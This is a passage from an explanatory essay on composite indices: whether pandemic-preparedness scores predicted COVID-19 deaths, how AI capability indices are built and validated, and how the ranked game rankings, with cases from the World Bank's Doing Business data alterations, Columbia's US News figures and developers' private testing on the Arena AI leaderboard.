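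Mortality ratio = excess deaths / Σ(American death rate at each age × number of people of that age)

Suppose the American rates were 0.1% for people under 65 and 2% for everyone else. Two countries each have a million people and 2,400 excess deaths. If 20% of the first country's people are 65 or over, its expected deaths are 800 + 4,000 = 4,800 and its ratio is 0.5. If only 5% of the second country's people are that old, its expected deaths are 950 + 1,000 = 1,950 and its ratio is 1.23. The crude death rates are equal, but the younger country did much worse for its age structure.

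The correlation between GHS scores and excess death rates was 0.11 before this adjustment and −0.39 after it. With income held constant, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79. Ledesma and colleagues mainly used the 2021 edition, but the pre-pandemic edition gave nearly identical results. The United States remained an exception, with the highest score but only the 41st lowest ratio among 57 high-income countries.

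They conclude that preparation saved lives, but the evidence is weaker than their main result suggests. That result used excess-death estimates from a model by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. To their credit, they also report that the association vanished when they used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* instead. Some of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, according to the GHS Index website, so the index's makers helped to evaluate it.

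Of the index's categories, "risk environment" had the strongest correlation with deaths, at −0.59. It covers things like effective government, infrastructure and social inclusion, which help a country in almost any crisis. The indicator for emergency response operations had a correlation of only −0.03. With the two alternative estimates of deaths, only risk environment still had the expected association.

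Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*. Across all 59 countries they studied, higher GHS scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When they separated advanced from emerging economies, the association weakened and was no longer significant in most years. They think the index works better as a sign of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries. However, smaller groups with a narrower range of scores would weaken the association even if preparation helped, so the result doesn't prove that preparation was useless.

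The early studies were probably wrong to suggest that preparedness was associated with more deaths. But finding that higher index scores went with fewer deaths doesn't establish that the index measures *preparedness*, because a general measure of wealth and good government might have predicted the deaths just as well. To validate the index fairly, researchers need to choose the outcome and the adjustments before anyone sees the results, and then compare the index with a simple alternative such as income.

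Anyone who compares AI capability scores with results from real use could make the same mistakes. People probably give their hardest tasks to the strongest models, so those models could fail more often despite being better. A company that checks AI work carefully will also find more errors than one that doesn't.

### One number or several?

Mahbub ul Haq, the economist who led the first Human Development Reports, wanted governments to look beyond national income. He asked fellow economist Amartya Sen to help develop an index. Sen objected that a single figure couldn't capture the complexity of people's lives. Haq replied that only another simple number could compete with national income for attention, and Sen was persuaded. Alkire's *Measures of Human Development* likewise describes later indices as tools to attract policy-makers' attention, expose poor performance and encourage improvement.

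A 2009 report for the French government by Sen, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean-Paul Fitoussi compared a single measure of sustainability to a car gauge that combines speed and remaining fuel, which would not help the driver. Ravallion quotes the report's phrase "large and eclectic dashboard" to explain why people faced with hundreds of indicators still want one number. Andrea Saltelli, who helped write the OECD handbook, doubted that people who favor combining indicators and people who oppose it would ever settle their dispute. He placed composites somewhere between analysis and advocacy.

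*Pointing the way* (El Kotob, 2025) compares an index to a stranger pointing towards Dubai, whose directions are useful even if the angle isn't exact. This is a reasonable defence of a rough index if somebody has checked that the direction is right. Haq's defence helps capability indices less than it helped the HDI, because AI progress already gets plenty of attention. People who use these indices to choose a model or judge the speed of progress need accuracy more than publicity.

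*Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which are nine separate scales for human abilities such as language, creativity and social interaction. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved to performance that matches every aspect of the human ability. AI's rating on each scale is the highest level at which it performs reliably. Thirty experts helped develop the scales over five years, and 25 researchers reviewed them.

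The OECD doesn't combine its nine scales into an overall score, so a high rating in language can't offset a low one in social interaction. However, it suggests that level 5 on all nine could define human-level general intelligence, which would mean judging AI by its lowest rating. The scales should also outlast most benchmarks because human abilities change slowly.

The ratings go out of date quickly. The first set describes AI in November 2024, so it is almost no use for judging current models, and the OECD planned its first update for early 2026. The experts also had to rely on their own judgement where good tests didn't exist, especially for creativity and social interaction. Because the ratings describe the state of the art in general, they can't help anyone choose between two models.

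Artificial Analysis offers a compromise, with separate composites for six professional fields. According to Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the weights reflect how often each capability appears in real tasks, much as a price index weights goods by household spending. Two of the six show how much the weights can differ:

| Component | Legal | Strategy and operations |
|---|---|---|
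| Knowledge of the field | 30% | 25% |
| AA-Briefcase (long business projects) | 25% | 30% |
| HLE-Diamond (reasoning) | 15% | – |
| Avoidance of false answers | 15% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 10% | 5% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5% | 35% |

Suppose model A scores 20 points higher than model B on avoiding false answers, B scores 20 points higher on business software, and they are otherwise equal. A leads by 2 points in the legal index, and B leads by 6 in the strategy and operations index. They tie in the general Intelligence Index because each of the two components has a weight of 5%.

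These are clearly formative indices, and they provide a better answer to Ravallion's question about the concept than a general index can. But how often a task comes up doesn't show how much it matters. A lawyer may rarely need to cite an obscure case, yet one invented citation could do more damage than many clumsy paragraphs. The six indices also share most of their tests, and AA-Briefcase supplies between 15% and 30% of each, so agreement between them is weak evidence of broad ability.

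### What should a capability index predict?

An index for one profession has a fairly natural test. If the legal index works, experienced lawyers should prefer the work of higher-scoring models when they don't know which model produced it. A reflective index needs a broader test. If the Epoch Capabilities Index measures general capability, it should predict performance on tasks that weren't used to calculate it.

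The best recent evidence that a capability index measures what its name claims is its relation to the time horizon, measured by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete about half the time. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. In August 2026 Epoch wrote that the index had been highly correlated with the logarithm of the time horizon until METR's measure saturated.

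This correlation is encouraging because METR's time horizon has a more concrete meaning than a point on Epoch's scale. However, the time horizon is also based on a set of test tasks, so the correlation is between two kinds of test. Both measures have risen over time, and almost any two things that grow steadily will correlate. A stricter check would compare models released within a few months of each other, as Jang and colleagues compared countries within economic groups. If the higher-scoring models in each period also had longer time horizons, the index would provide information that the release date does not.

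Outcomes from real work would be more convincing. Epoch points to the Remote Labor Index, in which AI systems attempt projects from freelancing platforms and people judge the results against professionals' work. Epoch also hopes that an extra point at the frontier might translate into a certain amount of revenue, but this has not been established. Revenue also depends on prices, marketing and how many customers a company already has, so it would need at least as much adjustment as the COVID-19 deaths did.

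## What happens when the ranked respond to the ranking?

An index can also stop measuring what it is named for because those it ranks start trying to score well. Suppose an index ranks countries by how many days it takes to register a company in the largest city. A government can make registration faster everywhere, which is a real improvement. It can open a fast counter in that one city and change nothing elsewhere, which moves effort to what the index measures. Or it can report five days when the true figure is 20. All three raise the score, so readers can't tell from the score alone which one happened.

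### The Doing Business index

From 2003 to 2019, the World Bank scored countries on how easy their regulations made it to run a business. The last edition ranked 190 economies in ten areas, such as starting a company, getting credit and paying taxes.

Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, found that the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking dominated rival measures of the business climate and led governments to change their regulations. In their survey experiment, the ranking also affected how professional investors saw a country's prospects. Prime Minister Narendra Modi ordered faster reforms after India ranked low, and Rwanda designed reforms in 2018 specifically to improve its standing.

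Whether businesses benefited is less clear. Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Chart of the Week #3*, point out that better scores didn't reliably go with more favorable answers from firms in the World Bank's own survey. Governments may have changed little besides the rules the index measured, or the index may have been a poor measure to begin with. It counted the burdens of regulation but none of the benefits, so a country could rise by abolishing a useful safety rule.

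Chile fell from 34th in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking in 2014, when the socialist Michelle Bachelet returned to the presidency, to 57th in 2017, Business Recorder reported. In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the bank's chief economist, apologised to Chile for changes in method that had given the wrong impression of its business climate. He also hinted at political manipulation, but retracted the hint within days and resigned the same month.

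Sandefur and Wadhwa recalculated the ranks with a fixed set of indicators and countries, and concluded that changes in method had caused the large swings in Chile's rank. The recalculation made much less difference for most other countries, and they thought a plot against Chile unlikely. Augusto López-Claros, who had run the index, replied in Mother Jones' *Lopez-Claros Replies to Charges of Gaming World Bank Rankings* (2018). He accepted that new methods explained part of Chile's fall but rejected the charge that they targeted the country. He noted that over four editions Chile had made two reforms, Colombia six and Mexico eight. Another defence, the Center for Global Development's *Wrong Criticisms of Doing Business* (2018), adds that an outside review in 2013 had asked for broader indicators.

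Sandefur and Wadhwa also make a criticism that doesn't depend on bad intentions. The team could see how a new method affected the ranking before adopting it. They argue that if a change had sent Chile to first place, the team would surely have looked at it again. Checking only the results that look wrong can bias an index even if each change is defensible.

Morck and Shou (2018), in *On the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators*, then audited the data for Chile and 12 other economies in the 2015, 2016 and 2017 editions. They found no manipulation but thought frequent changes of method had made the index less useful. Their audit didn't cover the 2018 edition, which had come out more than seven months earlier with altered figures for China.

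### The altered data

Staff reported the problem to their managers in June 2020. The World Bank disclosed it that August in its *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) and later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees for *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*.

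| Edition | Economy | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | Three data points, on starting a business, credit and taxes | Rank rose from 85th in the draft to 78th |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | One more point for legal rights, less time to comply with a new tax | Moved past Jordan to the top of the list of most improved economies |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | Matching change for a similar tax | No change in rank |
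| 2020 | Azerbaijan | Three reforms not counted | Lost nearly two points and its place on the most-improved list |

China had ranked 78th the year before, and its officials had complained that the rank did not reflect their reforms. The World Bank was asking its member countries for more capital at the time and expected China to play a key role. When the draft put China at 85th, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had staff calculate its rank with Hong Kong's data included, which would have lifted it to 70th. According to the investigators, the chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons and discussed using only the better-performing city, Beijing or Shanghai, instead of a weighted average of the two. But that would also have helped other countries with two surveyed cities.

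A small group of managers then looked for data points that were open to question and wouldn't affect other countries. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans, about which experts disagreed. The team gave China more credit for it, changed two other entries, and brought the country back to 78th. None of the changes was absurd, which made them hard to detect from outside.

The officials dispute their part in this. Georgieva, who had moved to the IMF by 2021, said she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role (IMF, 2021). After eight meetings on the matter, the IMF's board decided that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly (MercoPress, 2021). Kurtenbach (2021) reported that the board had full confidence in her. The investigators found no proof that Kim had ordered any false data, and Kim suggested that aides might have misread a wish to be informed.

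Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index who was advising Georgieva in 2017, denied any role in revising the 2018 edition and said he didn't remember an email in which he approved the changes. The investigators believed the staff instead, partly because of emails and building-access records. Djankov defended the decision on Azerbaijan, whose government he suspected of influencing the people who answered the Bank's questionnaires. The team had rechecked those answers and confirmed most of the reforms. Djankov said two officials had asked for Jordan to be displaced, but both denied it.

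The Bank's internal auditors had already found that the controls were weak. The World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020) reports that nine of the 15 staff they interviewed said they had been pressured to manipulate data, and eight said they had done so. Five of the nine known irregularities passed through all three stages of the team's review. Additional review doesn't help much if the reviewers are following the same orders as the people whose work they check.

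The World Bank also sold advice to governments, some of it on improving the conditions that the index measured. Saudi Arabia was an important customer. A higher score made the advice look effective, so the Bank had an interest in the results even when nobody asked for special treatment.

### The index's successor

The World Bank closed Doing Business in September 2021 and replaced it with Business Ready, or B-READY. The new index gives separate scores for regulations, public services and how efficiently the two work in practice, with no overall country ranking. Dropping the ranking removes the single number that governments fought over, but also much of the publicity that had encouraged reform.

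The World Bank's *Business Ready 2025*, the latest edition, came out on 29 December 2025 and covers 101 economies. A fuller edition is due in 2026, but in late November the Bank still listed the 2025 edition as its newest. The Bank has published a manual of the protocols and safeguards for producing the report, and it has staff outside the project rerun the calculations. San Martin and Huryol (2025), in *B-READY 2025*, reproduced every exhibit in the report from its data and code.

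Rerunning the code is a useful check for calculation errors and undocumented changes to the formulas. It wouldn't have exposed the changes to China's data, because the managers altered the entries before the final calculation, and the code would have ranked China 78th again using the altered data.

### Law schools and Columbia University

US News & World Report, an American publisher, ranks universities partly on figures that the universities supply. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed more than a hundred deans, administrators and professors at law schools about its law school ranking. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), they describe how schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores. Some schools gave their graduates temporary jobs so that the graduates counted as employed. Others put students with low scores into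 part-time programmes, which the ranking ignored at the time.

Some responses are hard to classify. A careers office that works harder to place graduates helps them, but one that spends the time tracking down graduates who already have jobs mostly helps the school. The ranking could also reinforce itself, because part of a school's score came from a reputation survey, and people who knew little about a school could fall back on its previous rank.

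Columbia University reported false figures. In 2021 it shared second place among national universities. In early 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematician at Columbia, compared the figures behind that rank with public sources. The university had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus estimated from its course directory that the share was between 63% and 67%.

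US News withdrew Columbia's rank in July 2022. In September the university admitted that it had used outdated or incorrect methods and published a new figure of 57%, even lower than Thaddeus's estimate. Columbia came 18th in that month's ranking. The drop of 16 places doesn't measure how much the false data had helped, because Columbia supplied no data that year and US News had to use other sources.

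Columbia stopped taking part in the US News undergraduate ranking in 2023, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by former students. Yale, Harvard and other leading law schools withdrew from the law ranking in late 2022. For law schools, US News now relies more on data they must report to their accreditor. It has also dropped class size from its main university ranking, which removes the incentive to misreport class sizes but also the reward for keeping classes small.

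### Private testing on an AI leaderboard

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings. An AI model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their comparisons.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. The researchers found that developers could test several unnamed versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

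Selecting the best score raises it even if all the versions are identical. Every rating contains some random error, and the highest rating probably has a lucky one. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, which is roughly what a thousand votes would give, the expected gains are:

| Identical versions tested | Expected gain from choosing the highest rating |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
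| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of a small model from Cohere scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit this noise by publishing only the higher score.

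The two sides disagree much more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' paper reports simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that such figures depend entirely on how much the researchers assumed the scores would vary, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation supports Arena. Three thousand votes reduce the standard error to about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions should gain about 14.

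New votes reduce the error further. If a model's rating is 20 points too high after 1,000 votes and it then receives 3,000 unbiased votes, the combined rating is about 5 points too high.

A gain of 50 or 100 points would therefore have to come mostly from real differences between the versions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply to the simulation, argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. But the version that wins the most votes may not be the best at anything else, and may not even be the version that people can use. Meta's entry for Llama 4 reached second place, while the downloadable version later came 32nd. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the first version to please human voters.

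Developers can also train models on Arena users' prompts. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how far a model would rise on the leaderboard. The experiment is still good evidence that training can improve a score much more than it improves general ability.

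OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of these data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena complained that the paper undercounted open models and put their share at 40.9%. But the paper counts models with fully open code separately, and adding their 8.9% brings its total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score and limit the number of private versions, perhaps to three at a time. Arena has done neither, and its policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions and withdraw them. Arena now marks a score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena publishes a list of the models it has retired.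 These rules address lucky scores and developers releasing a different model from the one they tested, but the public still can't see how many versions a developer tried.

### Tests that outsiders can't see

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private, held-out tests in its index to 40%, partly, it said, to prevent gaming (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5 raised the share of tests with private questions or held-out answers to 60% in October. If developers don't have the questions, they can't train on them or publish only their best attempts.

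Keeping test questions secret has limits, though. Testing a model that runs on its developer's computers requires sending the questions there, and the developer could in principle keep them unless a contract or a technical safeguard prevents it. A developer can also train for a known type of task without having the exact questions.

Outsiders also can no longer check the test for errors in the answer key, ambiguous questions or tasks that happen to suit one company's models, or rerun it to see whether they get the same score. The 60% figure is also hard to verify, because Artificial Analysis doesn't list the tests behind it. FrontierCode, AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience and the physics test add up to 55%, and it isn't clear where the other 5% comes from.

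The company has published a subset of the questions in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, and models score about the same on these as on the private set. Outsiders can inspect the public questions and repeat that part of the test. If a later model did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, this would suggest that it had trained on the public ones. FrontierCode's tasks, which carry 15% of the index, are all private.

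### Who checks the index builders?

An index builder that collects its own data doesn't have to trust the figures its subjects supply. Independent counting would have prevented Columbia's inflated class-size figures. Artificial Analysis collects all the scores it uses, while Epoch AI collects only some of its own. Arena collects its own votes, but developers choose which of their unreleased models receive a public score. Doing Business also collected its data independently of governments, but this didn't protect the data from the World Bank's own managers.

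Publishing data lets outsiders find some errors. Thaddeus needed little more than a course directory to refute the class sizes Columbia reported. Epoch AI publishes the code for its index, so critics can more easily test choices such as how it treats perfect scores. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, but Singh and colleagues still had to collect thousands of comparisons from the site to find the private versions.

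A plausible false entry is much harder to spot. Doing Business published its data, yet China's altered figures went uncorrected for more than two and a half years. They came to light because eight staff members reported them, and according to Machen and colleagues, the team raised its concerns only after Djankov had left. Protecting employees who object could therefore be as important for an AI index as open data, especially if its tests are private.

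Outside auditors can examine what the public can't, but they can miss problems outside their remit, as Morck and Shou did. Tests of a formula's robustness, like the JRC's, would not reveal that somebody had altered an answer, so an auditor of a private AI test would also need to read the questions, rerun some of the models and check the grading. Singh and colleagues' study was in effect an outside audit of Arena, but several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and some of their main findings don't depend on trusting them, since Arena confirms that it allows private testing of several versions.

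Disclosing funding helps readers see where to look for bias, but doesn't remove it. Like the World Bank, Arena ranks its own customers. It sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks, and The Next Web (2026) reported that this service was earning at a rate of about $30 million a year within months of its launch in September 2025. This relationship gives outsiders a good reason to want the private scores, though it isn't evidence that Arena favours its customers.

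Disclosure also has to come early enough. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks in Epoch's index, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch didn't disclose the funding until December 2024, after many mathematicians had contributed problems, and later called its lack of openness a mistake. It is more open about the paper behind its index, which it says Google DeepMind funded and researchers from the company's AGI Safety & Alignment team helped write. Epoch describes the index itself as an independent product over which it has full rights.

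The remaining safeguard is to separate the people who choose the method from those with a stake in the results. None of the AI builders does this completely. Google DeepMind's researchers helped develop a method that now ranks Google's models. Cognition sells an AI coding agent, and it wrote FrontierCode for its own purposes and keeps the tasks private. There is no sign that either company biased the results, and an Anthropic model held the record on Epoch's index in November.

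Readers worried about Google's role can refit Epoch's index without any benchmark they distrust. They can also recalculate the Artificial Analysis index without FrontierCode. But they can't judge whether FrontierCode's 15% weight is justified, because only people with access to its tasks can tell whether those tasks are fair.
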